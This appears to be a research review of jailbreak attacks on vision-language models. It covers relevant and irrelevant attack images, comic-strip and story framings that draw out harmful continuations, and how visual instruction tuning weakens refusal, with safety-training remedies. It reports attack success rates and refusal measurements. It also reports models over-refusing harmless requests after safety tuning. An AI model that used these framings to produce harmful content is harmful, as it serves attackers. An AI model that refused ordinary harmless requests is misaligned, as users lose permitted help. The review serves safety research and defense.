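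Relevance may also have affected the other four models. With 313 requests, the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 6 to 10 points, depending on the model. Gemma-3-4B's confidence interval extends to a 12-point fall, as large as the one in Qwen3-VL-8B, while the intervals for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking rule out a fall that large. Claude's result is hard to interpret because its provider blocked some requests before the model answered, and blocked more in some conditions than in others.

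Very low and very high rates also limited what the experiments could detect. With another type of composite, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in any condition, so changing the pictures couldn't lower its rate. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's rate was above 80% in all the conditions in the table, which left little room for relevant scenes to raise it.

Further tests gave weaker support. On a second benchmark, with 119 usable requests, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 34% to 28% after reassignment, but the test could reliably detect only a fall of about 13 percentage points or more. Gemma-3-4B's rate was 45.8% in both conditions. A check with 120 requests was meant to test whether closer similarity between image and request produces a larger effect. The result was inconclusive because the two estimates had opposite signs and the two sets of scenes were about equally similar to the requests.

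### Padding and disagreement between judges

Chen and colleagues tested two layouts of a composite image, both with unrelated photographs from the same pool. Gemma-3-4B's success rate was 60% when the photographs were placed on white backgrounds and 41% when they were resized to fill their panels. This 19-point gap is larger than the relevance effect in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The padded version was 84% white pixels and the other was 33%, but the photographs were also resized differently, so the padding may not explain the whole 19-point gap. Each rate comes from one answer per request. Even so, the gap is a reason to distrust comparisons between relevant and irrelevant images with different layouts.

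Measured success rates also depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a second automated judge and found that the success rates under the two judges typically differed by about 10 points. The gap ranged from about 2 to 18 points depending on the images, so subtracting one condition's rate from another's doesn't completely cancel out a judge's leniency.

Reassigning the scenes also reduced harmful answers from Qwen3-VL-8B when the second judge scored them. The rate fell by 20.8 percentage points, from 32.3% to 11.5%, compared with 11.9 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. A person labelled 250 responses from a related experiment, and the labels matched GPT-4o-mini's for 80% of them.

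### What mismatched scenes might do

The result for Qwen3-VL-8B has another possible explanation. The reassigned scenes were made for other harmful requests, so they may show a second harmful subject that the request doesn't mention, which could make the model more cautious. In that case, mismatched scenes would be preventing harmful answers, rather than relevant scenes encouraging them. A simple search for refusal phrases found refusals in 64% of answers with reassigned scenes and 50% with relevant ones. This fits that explanation, but refusals would also rise if losing the relevant scene made the model less willing to answer.

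Chen and colleagues tested part of this explanation. In the first reassignment, 84% of requests received scenes from a different category of harm. They then gave each request scenes made for another request in the same category. The success rate still fell, from 23.2% to 14.3%. A clash between categories therefore can't account for most of the effect, although a reassigned scene could still add a second harmful subject from the same category.

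The comparison with ordinary photographs also suggests that an image's relevance contributes to harmful completions. With three answers per request, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of harmful completions was 9.3 points higher with relevant scenes than with unrelated photographs, which weren't made to show anything harmful. But the photographs differ from the generated scenes in other ways, so this comparison has the same problem as the 25-point gap in Gemma-3-4B.

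Three controls that Chen and colleagues describe but didn't run would help:

- Harmless generated scenes that don't match the request would show whether mismatched harmful scenes suppress answers. If the success rate rose to the level seen with relevant scenes, suppression would be the better explanation.
- Harmless scenes on the same topic would show whether the picture has to depict harm or only share the subject.
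- A relevant scene with a harmless restatement of the request would help separate a shared topic from a more general fit between image and text.

They also recommend repeating the main test with a plan fixed in advance. Detecting a six-point effect with 80% probability would take about 830 requests.

### Comparing the two estimates

The studies' average effects aren't very far apart, although one reports a rise across several models and the other a significant effect in only one. In the reassignment control, removing relevance lowered the success rate by an average of 3.8 points across the five models, or 5.8 points without Claude. In *MMJailBench*, relevant images raised the success rate by 8 to 9.4 points over blank and nature images. Even the difference between Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B in the reassignment control could be due to chance, because their confidence intervals overlap considerably.

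The two estimates measure different things. *MMJailBench* compares relevant images with nature, noise and blank images, none of which shows a menacing scene or an official document, so its estimate includes any effect such pictures have regardless of whether they match the request. The three controls gave similar results, which suggests that colour, texture and detail mattered little on average in those four models. But showing that the match itself was responsible would require swapping the relevant images between aims.

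The reassignment control isolates the effect of the match much better, but in a more unusual setting. The relevant scenes surround writing that already conveys the harmful request, so the control measures what a matching background adds to an attack image, not what happens when someone types a request and attaches one relevant photograph. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) also reports higher success rates when the image and text match more closely, in a controlled test on a different dataset.

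Plain harmful requests have produced less consistent results. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compared refusals in ten models when the same harmful text came with a harmful image, a blank image or no image. Five refused more than 90% of requests in every condition, and changing the image made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one, and in about half of the cases where it switched to complying, it referred to the image first. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate instead rose from 85.6% without an image to between 88% and 99% with any image, even a blank one.

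## Tests in which the model continues a harmful text or story

Most safety tests give the model a request, which it can answer or refuse. But a model can also produce harmful text by finishing something someone else began, such as an abusive sentence or a story about a crime. This is called a harmful continuation. Images make many open models more likely to produce one, though it's hard to tell how much of the increase depends on what the image shows.

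### Why continuing differs from answering

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in existing text. For a document with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, training reduces

$$-\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. This rewards text that fits its context, and a passage that begins with abuse often goes on with more abuse. The objective doesn't distinguish a harmful continuation from a harmless one.

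The harm in these tests is in the passage, and the instruction to continue it contains no harmful question. Safety training on direct requests may therefore not prevent a harmful continuation, although some models do refuse.

An image can make one continuation much more likely than the others. Suppose a story stops just after Mira hears scratching behind the cellar door and pulls it open. The next sentence could introduce a kitten, a mouse, or a branch moving in the wind. If the story comes with a picture of a wet kitten on stone steps, the kitten becomes the obvious choice. In terms of probability,

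$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{story}, \text{picture}) \propto p(\text{next} \mid \text{story}) \times p(\text{picture} \mid \text{next}, \text{story})$$

If the kitten version has a 30% chance based on the story alone, and this picture is ten times as likely to accompany that version as any other, the chance rises to 3 / (3 + 0.7), or about 81%. A picture of a fruit bowl would fit every version equally badly, so the chance would stay at 30%. A picture also makes less difference when the text already makes one continuation nearly certain.

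Some models respond to visual context that they should ignore. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) asked models to classify the sentiment of 100 short texts, each shown with a video that matched the sentiment, contradicted it or was neutral. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%. LiveCC-7B was right 84% of the time with matching videos and 83% with neutral ones, but only 50% with contradictory ones, even though the text alone was enough to answer.

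### Partial texts with relevant and irrelevant images

*MultiTrust* (2024), a benchmark covering several kinds of risk, tested 21 models on 80 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that can lead to toxic language. Each model continued the same openings without an image, with irrelevant images, and with a relevant image generated from the text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025, an extended version of the benchmark) describe the irrelevant images as random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs. They averaged the results over three images of each kind.

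The table shows how often models refused or warned that the text was inappropriate. The first row is an average calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Text only | Irrelevant images | Relevant image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 open models | 49% | 38% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.8% | 18.1% | 10.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 76.2% | 32.2% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 72.5% | 78.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 26.2% | 98.6% | 93.8% |
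| Gemini Pro | 75.0% | 29.7% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3 | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

For the open models, about half of the fall in refusals came from adding any image, and the other half came from the image being relevant. Their toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed the same pattern, averaging 0.40 with text only, 0.46 with irrelevant images and 0.51 with relevant ones. Relevant images produced a higher score than irrelevant ones in 14 of the 17 models.

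The effect of relevance varied between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate fell by 51 points with irrelevant images and by 59 with relevant ones. mPLUG-Owl2's fell by 67 points with relevant images, and relevance accounted for 23 of those points. *MultiTrust* suggests that images prompt open models to perform familiar visual tasks such as captioning, so they overlook the threat in the text. That would explain why noise or a block of colour can be enough to lower refusal rates.

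The commercial models mostly became more cautious. Gemini Pro was unusual in that it refused far less often with irrelevant images but nearly every time with relevant ones. An image generated from a toxic text may itself look alarming, which could trigger a refusal by the model or by a separate filter around it.

This comparison nearly isolates relevance, but the two sets of images also differ in other ways. The relevant images all came from one image generator and may have shown something menacing, while the irrelevant ones included plain colours and noise. Shuffling the relevant images among the texts would have removed most of this difference.

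### How much optimized images add

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used many more texts in *Red Team Diffuser* (also known as RedDiffuser). They optimized images to provoke toxic continuations from LLaVA-1.5-7B, but their simpler conditions are more informative about ordinary relevant images.

The texts came from a subset of RealToxicityPrompts that is especially likely to produce toxic continuations. Of its 1,199 partial texts, Wang and colleagues used the first 132 to optimize the images and kept the rest as a hold-out set. They compared four conditions:

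- **Text only:** LLaVA received the partial text without an image.
- **One generated image:** Gemini described a picture that kept the text's subject and leaned towards its harmful meaning, and an ordinary image generator made it. LLaVA's output played no part in choosing the picture.
- **Selected image:** The picture came from the same generator, but toxicity scores for LLaVA's output guided the choice of description.
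- **Optimized image:** The generator itself had been adjusted to produce more toxic continuations.

Two automated scorers, Detoxify and Perspective, rated the outputs. Detoxify is an open classifier that Wang and colleagues also used during optimization. Perspective is a Google service that they used only for the final tests. Each scores six attributes from 0 to 1, and an output counts as toxic if any attribute scores above 0.5. The attributes differ slightly, with Detoxify including insults where Perspective includes sexually explicit language.

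The table gives the share of toxic outputs. The last row uses the highest result among four versions of the optimized images.

| Condition | First 132 texts, Detoxify | First 132 texts, Perspective | Hold-out set, Detoxify | Hold-out set, Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.01% | 53.03% | 70.54% | 70.00% |
| One generated image | 55.72% | 55.30% | 76.64% | 75.63% |
| Selected image | 64.12% | 58.33% | 77.57% | 77.60% |
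| Optimized image | 68.70% | 62.12% | 79.45% | 79.28% |

On the hold-out set, the text alone led to toxic output about 70% of the time. When scored with Detoxify, the best optimized images added 8.9 points. A single generated image, made without using toxicity scores to choose or optimize it, added 6.1 points, or 68% of that gain. With Perspective, the share is 61%.

Selecting images added another 0.9 points, as measured by Detoxify, and optimization added 1.9. If we count selection as part of the baseline, 79% of the gain came before optimization. But selection already used feedback from LLaVA, so the single generated image is the better baseline.

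The results on the first 132 texts are less certain. Detoxify's percentages correspond to a fall from 76 toxic outputs with text only to 73 with one ordinary, relevant generated image, while Perspective's correspond to a rise from 70 to 73. The six-point rise on the much larger hold-out set is better evidence that adding such an image made a difference, but it doesn't show that the image's relevance mattered, because Wang and colleagues didn't test blank or unrelated images. In *MultiTrust*, irrelevant images accounted for about 80% of the rise in this same model's average toxicity score, so relevance may explain little of the six points.

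The outputs counted as "toxic" in this study were mostly swearing and insults, which are much milder than instructions for a crime. On the hold-out set with text only, Detoxify labelled 60% of outputs obscene and 35% insulting, but only 2.5% threatening. With the version of the optimized images that had the highest overall rate, the figures were 67%, 42% and 4.2%.

Some of that language may have come from the texts. In the paper's example, LLaVA repeats the partial sentence before extending it, and the scoring formula applies to the model's output. If the scorers rated the repeated text too, even a mild ending to an obscene opening would count as toxic. This would raise the rate in every condition and leave less room for an image to make a difference.

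Wang and colleagues also tried the optimized images on two other models. Gemini 1.5 Flash's toxicity rate rose from 76.2% to 81.3%, while Llama 3.2 Vision 11B's rose from 15.0% to 41.9%. Llama's lower starting rate doesn't fully explain its larger increase, because the odds of a toxic output rose by a factor of about four for Llama and 1.4 for Gemini. Wang and colleagues attribute Llama's low starting rate to frequent refusals, so the images may have made it refuse less often. They didn't test either model with an ordinary image, so the results don't show whether the images needed to be optimized.

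### Comics with a missing ending

A story gives a model another reason to continue harmful material, which it can treat as part of the plot. In MMJailBench, story framing had a higher average success rate than system-role framing, although all the images there accompanied a stated harmful aim. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) puts the aim inside a comic.

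The ComicJailbreak benchmark uses simple three-panel comics. The first two panels introduce a character and a situation, and the third shows a short written version of the harmful goal, for example as a title on a sheet of paper. The model plays a comic writer and fills in placeholders with what comes next, such as the article that the character writes.

The five story types are an article, computer code, a set of instructions, a social media message and a speech. Tan and colleagues started with 200 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Some goals didn't suit every story type, so they ended up with 1,167 comics. They tested six commercial models from the Gemini and GPT-5 families and 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Kimi families.

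They compared the comics with three other ways of presenting the same goals:

- the goal as plain text;
- a text-only jailbreak that tells the model how to respond and discourages refusals;
- the goal written over an unrelated meme.

An attack counted as successful if at least two of three automated judges rated the response harmful. Attack success rates for plain text averaged about 11% and ranged from 3% to 29%. Writing the goal over a meme lowered the average to between 5% and 6%. The average was almost the same for all three memes, although they differed in how similar they were to the goals.

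The comics usually raised the success rate a great deal. Article comics allow a fair comparison with plain text because every goal has one, and their success rate averaged about 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 14.5% with plain text to 64% with article comics. GPT-5 mini was an exception, as its rate fell from 8.5% to 1.5%.

Tan and colleagues emphasize a higher figure, the ensemble rate, which counts a goal as successful if any of its comics produces a harmful answer. On this measure, all three Gemini models reached at least 90%, and 12 of the 14 open models exceeded 85%. The rates were 18.5% for GPT-5 mini, 31.5% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-5.1.

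The ensemble rate gives a comic up to five chances per goal, while plain text gets one. It also magnifies the judges' mistakes. Human annotators checked 2,869 responses and found that, on harmful goals, the judges' majority vote wrongly labelled 10% of harmless responses as harmful. If a model gave five harmless answers to a goal and the judges' errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 41%. The judges also missed 18% of the harmful responses, so not all their errors raise the rate.

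### Drawn and written versions of the same story

Tan and colleagues point out that each of their comics combines three possible causes of harmful completions: the model sees an image, plays a role, and fills in the missing part of a story. The main results therefore can't show which one matters. To investigate, they gave three of the open models the same stories as text only, and separately gave those models the reworded goals with no story or image.

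The table shows the ensemble attack success rates.

| Model | Reworded goals only | Text-only story | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

The first column shows how much the ensemble measure and the rewording can raise the rate on their own. Gemma's rate with one plain request per goal was 19.5%, less than half its rate here. Comparing the comics with plain text therefore exaggerates the effects of both the story and the image.

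The text-only story produced nearly all of the remaining increase for Qwen, and for Gemma it produced a larger increase than the comics did. Only Llama had a much higher rate with the comics than with the text-only story. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models are vulnerable mainly to the story framing, which prompts them to continue the story and play a role, and that drawing the story strengthens this effect in some models.

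The results for individual story types favor the comics slightly more. In 15 comparisons between comics and text-only stories, five for each model, the comics had the higher rate in nine and the text-only stories in five, with one tie. The largest difference was for Llama's social media messages, where the rate was 20% with the text-only story and 68% with the comic. For Qwen, comics raised the rates for messages and speeches by 24.5 percentage points each. For Gemma's instructions, the rate was lower with the comic (69%) than with the text-only story (79.5%).

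All three models also refused fewer harmless goals when the story was a comic than when it was text only. For Llama, the share of these goals with at least one refusal fell from 29% to 13%. Presenting the story as a comic may therefore make models less likely to refuse, whether or not the goal is harmful.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues removed either the first or the second panel of the comic. This changed the ensemble rates by no more than six points, and sometimes raised them. If the pictures worked by building up a scene that made the harmful ending more likely, removing part of the scene should have weakened the effect. It mostly didn't, although no version removed both panels.

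The third panel introduces another difference, because the model has to read the harmful goal from the image, whereas the text-only story includes it in the text. Llama's higher rates, and some of the results in MM-SafetyBench, could therefore come from where the harmful words appear rather than from what the images depict. The low rates with memes suggest that putting the words in an image isn't enough by itself, but it might matter once the model is completing a story.

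### The comparison still missing

There is fairly good evidence that images can make older open models continue partial texts in harmful ways more often. The evidence that relevant images have more effect than irrelevant ones is weaker, but *MultiTrust* found a difference in most of those models. Tan and colleagues show that a comic can produce more harmful answers than the same story in words, at least in Llama and for some story types in Qwen. They don't show that this happens because the pictures match the story.

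Testing whether a relevant picture affects how a model continues a harmful story would require keeping the whole unfinished story, including its harmful goal, in the text and changing only the picture. Each story would appear with no picture, with its own wordless illustration, and with an illustration made for another story, always with the same instruction to continue. Repeating these three conditions with and without a role for the model to play, and with and without placeholders for it to fill, would also show whether the picture matters only when the model has one of those tasks. None of these studies makes that comparison for stories.

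## Training studies: how learning to follow instructions about images affects refusal

The experiments described so far tested finished models. Other researchers changed how models were trained, which gives a better chance of finding out why a model that refuses a harmful request in text may answer it when an image is added.

One explanation is a broader version of Liu and colleagues' hypothesis about MM-SafetyBench. Visual instruction tuning starts with a model that refuses harmful requests in text and trains it to give helpful answers about images, using few or no examples of refusal. The model learns to interpret images without learning to refuse when their meaning is harmful.

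### What the tuning rewards

Visual instruction tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(I,x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, I, y_{<i})$$

Each training example has an image, a request and an answer, and the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the answers. If the training set contains no refusals of harmful requests, the loss doesn't rise when such refusals become less likely. Tuning can therefore make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even if no example teaches it to comply with one.

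Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?*, described two types of failure in text models, and both could apply here:

- **Competing objectives:** Training rewards a model for being helpful and for refusing harmful requests, and some prompts set these goals against each other. Visual tuning adds many more rewards for answering, so a picture that looks like the start of an ordinary question could tip the balance.
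- **Mismatched generalization:** A model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover. A vision-language model may recognise a dangerous object in a photograph, even though it learned to refuse only when words described the danger.

Both failures can happen in a model that has forgotten none of its safety training. Visual tuning may also cause forgetting, which would make the model refuse less often even in conversations without images. If mismatched generalization were the only problem, the model would refuse harmful text requests as often as before, and strengthening those refusals would do little for requests with images.

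### Refusal before and after visual tuning

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested for forgetting by giving the same text to vision-language models and to the language models they were built on, as they were before visual tuning. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The table shows the models' refusal rates, calculated from the reported answer rates.

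| Language model → vision-language model | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.5% → 73.5% | 26.0% → 8.8% |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.5% → 90.0% | 24.8% → 14.8% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 97.0% → 83.5% | 31.6% → 11.2% |

After visual tuning, all three models refused fewer harmful questions and fewer harmless ones in tests without images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, both refusal rates fell by about 17 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. This looks more like a general shift towards answering than a loss of the ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones.

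Some of the drop in refusals came from harmful training examples. An automated classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data as unsafe, and Zong and colleagues retrained the models without them. The 7-billion-parameter model then refused 77.5% of the harmful questions, regaining only four of the 17 percentage points it had lost. The 13-billion-parameter model regained most of its smaller loss on this test, but it remained more vulnerable than Vicuna to a simple jailbreak phrase.

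In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed every training example in which one classifier flagged the text or another flagged the image, then tuned Llama-2-Chat-7B on the rest with LLaVA's method. The model's attack success rate on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after, so the tuning hadn't caused a general loss of ability.

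That 54.4% mostly reflects WildJailbreak, a large set of requests on which the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On the other set, SorryBench, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

These two studies are good evidence that visual instruction tuning weakens refusal. They don't show that the images are responsible, because neither study tuned the same language model on a similar amount of helpful text without images. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a small amount of text also weakened refusals. LLaVA-1.5's tuning data also included ordinary text conversations.

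### Adding refusals to the visual training

If the problem is that the training data lacks refusals, adding some should help. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images (977 harmful and 1,023 harmless). Each harmless image has one harmless request, which the model should answer, and one harmful request, which it should refuse. Each harmful image has a single request and an explanation of why the content is harmful. GPT-4 with vision wrote all of the roughly 3,000 resulting examples.

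Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard together with 5,000 of LLaVA's ordinary examples. On new images, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 87.5% to 0.9% when the image was harmless, and from 72.6% to 0.2% when it was harmful. On FigStep, a separate test with harmful instructions written in images, the rate fell from 90.4% to zero. A request counted as answered if the response contained no preset refusal phrase.

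The model stayed about as useful on harmless requests with harmless images. GPT-4 with vision rated its answers above reference answers 19.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% before. But the model refused 19.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 8.8%. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, it refused 58.4% of them.

VLGuard never pairs a harmful image with a request that the model should simply answer, so a model trained on it could learn to refuse whenever an image looks harmful. The test set has the same structure, so it wouldn't reveal this over-refusal.

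Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the visual tuning of Llama-2-Chat. The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 96.4% to 0.4%, but on SIUO, where the image and the request are each harmless alone, it fell only from 96.0% to 39.5%. The model had learned to refuse many harmful requests with images but had not reliably learned to tell when a combination is harmful. More specific examples can help with this. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) reports that 1,400 examples about such combinations raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of safe answers on SIUO from 26.3% to 69.5%, with 7.0% over-refusal.

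The 96.4% should be treated with caution, because the same measure gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an average of 97.3% across the three image tests, compared with 72% in the original MM-SafetyBench results. The differences between training methods are more informative than the rates themselves.

### Safety training that uses only text

Image safety data are expensive to produce, so it matters whether refusals learned from text carry over to images. Three studies tested this, and two found that the refusals mostly don't carry over.

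Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety set and kept the same 5,000 ordinary examples. Lee and colleagues trained another vision-language model, Tulu-2-VL, on pairs of better and worse answers, using either text-only safety data or data with images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) used a method called unlearning and got very different results.

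| Safety training | Attack success rate on text | Attack success rate with images |
|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues, text only | 6.5% → 0% | 87.5% → 85.1% (VLGuard, harmless images); 90.4% → 87.0% (FigStep) |
| Zong and colleagues, with images | 6.5% → 0% | 87.5% → 0.9%; 90.4% → 0% |
| Lee and colleagues, text only | 64.7% → 40.9% | 95.4% → 90.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, with images | 64.7% → 19.5% | 95.4% → 14.0% |
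| Chakraborty and colleagues, text only | 16.2% → 6.0% | 75.7% → 7.5% (Jailbreak in Pieces); 37.5% → 1.8% (miniJailBreakV) |

After text-only training, LLaVA refused all the harmful requests in AdvBench, a text benchmark, but still answered 85% of harmful requests paired with a harmless image, even though those requests were also typed. This fits mismatched generalization, although the two tests use different requests and AdvBench's may be easier to recognise as harmful. Text-only training did somewhat better with harmful images, where the share of requests answered fell from 72.6% to 56.6%.

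The comparison in Lee and colleagues' study is harder to interpret. Their text-only data was also much less effective than the data with images at reducing harmful answers to text prompts, so the text-only set may simply have been weaker.

Another of their experiments separates forgetting from poor transfer. They kept nine of Llama-2's 32 layers fixed during visual tuning, choosing layers that earlier research had linked to refusal. The text attack success rate was 41.3%, compared with 58.6% when all the layers could change. With images, the rates were 91.5% and 97.3%. Preserving more of the original refusals helped mainly in text, as mismatched generalization would predict. (The study reports 54.4% elsewhere for what should be the same fully tuned model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.)

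The unlearning in Chakraborty and colleagues' study reduces a loss with three parts:

$$-0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{drift}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, $\ell_{\text{refuse}}$ is its error in predicting refusals, and $\ell_{\text{drift}}$ measures how far its responses to normal requests move from those of the original model. The minus sign means training makes harmful answers less likely, while ordinary refusal training only makes refusals more likely. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this discourages harmful text regardless of how the request arrives, because the same language model writes every answer.

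Their results show that safety training doesn't always require images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, text-only unlearning reduced harmful answers to two kinds of image attack without lowering the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about images (68.5%, up from 68.2%). It also took about a sixth of the computing time of training with images.

But they didn't run ordinary text-only refusal training on the same data, so the difference from Zong and colleagues' result could come from the data or the tests rather than from unlearning. They also report only one overall rate for miniJailBreakV, which mixes attacks from eight sources, so the effect on plain relevant images is unknown. Their usefulness tests didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

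Training with images doesn't guarantee broad coverage either. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained the same model to refuse FigStep's images, its rate on Jailbreak in Pieces fell only from 75.7% to 61.1%. Training on a more varied set of image attacks lowered it to 7.9%.

Newer work has found similar gaps. *Text2VLM* (2025) reports that LLaVA and VILA models refused harmful prompts less often when the prompts combined images and text than when they were text alone. The difference was clearest on medical topics, but on the other topics the models already refused few of the text prompts. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one model refused 78.0% of a set of unsafe requests phrased as questions, but only 9.7% when the task was to locate something in the image. Both tasks used images, so learning to refuse in one visual task doesn't ensure refusal in another. Safety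 tuning raised the rates to 92.9% and 96.5%, respectively.

### Harmful training on a narrow topic

Gulati and Raval, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied a more extreme case by tuning Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples whose answers made racist assumptions about people in photographs. They then asked it general questions unrelated to the training, some with images. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning how harmful or prejudiced they were, and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question.

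The average misalignment score was 70.7 with images and 41.2 with text alone. With the smallest add-on weight matrices trained, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so a text-only test would have missed nearly all the damage. Further tuning on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but didn't remove it.

This shows that training on images can change a model's behaviour with images much more than its behaviour in text. It is weaker evidence about ordinary visual tuning, because the training answers were deliberately harmful and the scores don't measure refusal. The questions with images also differed from the text questions, which could explain part of the gap.

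### General erosion and the effect of relevance

The claim that visual tuning weakens refusal in general is different from the claim that it makes relevant images especially effective. If tuning raised a model's attack success rate from 10% to 40% with every kind of image, the first claim would be true and the second false. The second requires the gap between relevant and irrelevant images to grow:

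$$(R_{\text{relevant}} - R_{\text{irrelevant}})_{\text{after}} > (R_{\text{relevant}} - R_{\text{irrelevant}})_{\text{before}}$$

The experiments support the first claim well, though they lack a comparison with text-only tuning. There is much less evidence for the second claim. VLGuard training almost eliminated harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench, as the hypothesis about missing refusals predicts, but it also almost eliminated them on FigStep, which uses images of text. A general increase in refusals would explain both results.

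*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the effect of image relevance. The researchers compared LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with the language models they were built on, using 40 harmful questions, both plain and with each of four jailbreak prompts. The vision-language models received each question with a blank image and, separately, with the most closely matching picture from LLaVA's training data. The researchers labelled all 1,800 responses themselves.

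All three vision-language models gave more harmful responses than the language models they were built on. With plain questions, relevant images led to more harmful responses than blank ones, but with jailbreak prompts, blank images led to more. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that this is due to competing objectives, because the model has to respond to both the image and the question while also following its safety training. They suggest that a jailbreak prompt may influence the model more than the image does.

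The comparison shows an effect of relevant images in tuned models, at least with plain questions. It can't show that tuning created or enlarged the effect, because the original language models couldn't take images. A blank image also differs from a photograph in many ways besides relevance.

Tuning that weakens refusal in general could make relevant images look more effective, even if it taught the model nothing about relevance. For example, if a relevant image always doubles the odds of a harmful answer, a model that answers 1% of harmful requests paired with irrelevant images would answer about 2% with relevant ones. If tuning raises the rate with irrelevant images to 30%, the same doubling of the odds raises it to 46% with relevant ones, so the gap grows from about one percentage point to 16.

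Researchers could test the second claim using LLaVA's two training stages. After the first stage, the model accepts images but its language model is unchanged. Researchers could give it the same harmful requests with relevant and reassigned images at that point, and again after a second stage whose training data either includes or omits refusals. They would need to check each time that the model recognises the images, and to compare changes in odds as well as percentage points. None of these studies makes that comparison.

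### Models that follow instructions well and still refuse

A reasonable objection to blaming instruction-following is that a model that follows instructions better should also be better at following an instruction to be safe. Some recent, capable models also have low attack success rates.

Lee and colleagues' results partly support this objection. After ordinary visual tuning, Llama-2-Chat averaged 64.3% on three tests of visual ability, and its attack success rate with images was 96.2%. When the team mixed VLGuard into the same training, the model averaged 64.1% on the tests and its attack success rate fell to 3.1%. Learning to answer questions about images therefore doesn't have to make a model comply with harmful requests. The argument about visual tuning holds only when the training examples contain too few suitable refusals.

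But the refusals added in this experiment did little to stop text attacks, which still succeeded 44.8% of the time. Zong and colleagues' mixed training worked better, raising LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals of XSTest's harmful questions from 73.5% to 96.0%. The two studies used different language models and text tests, so it isn't clear why refusals learned with images carried over to text in Zong and colleagues' study but hardly at all in this one.

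Greater ability alone doesn't make a model safe either, as the range from 2% for GPT-5 to 78% for GLM-4.6V in MMJailBench suggests. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that older image attacks are becoming less effective. But in tests of six recent models, they found that safety training in text still doesn't automatically extend to harmful meaning in images.

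A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* quotes results from Rong and colleagues (2026) for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a much newer model than LLaVA-1.5. The Qwen model refused 21% of harmless requests in the MOSSBench test before VLGuard training and 95% afterwards.

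## Measurements inside models: what a relevant image changes

A model's answer doesn't show why it refused or complied, so researchers have measured the model's internal activations before it starts to answer, mostly in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models. In those models, adding an image makes the activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one, and undoing the change restores most refusals. However, a blank image weakens refusals in these models about as much as a photograph does, so the results explain little about why the image's relevance to the request should matter.

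### Finding a refusal signal

After each layer, the model has a vector for every token, which researchers call the hidden state. They usually record it at the last token of the prompt, because the first word of the answer depends on this state.

To look for a refusal signal, researchers run a set of harmful requests $H$ and a set of harmless ones $B$, record the hidden state $h$ at one layer, and subtract the averages:

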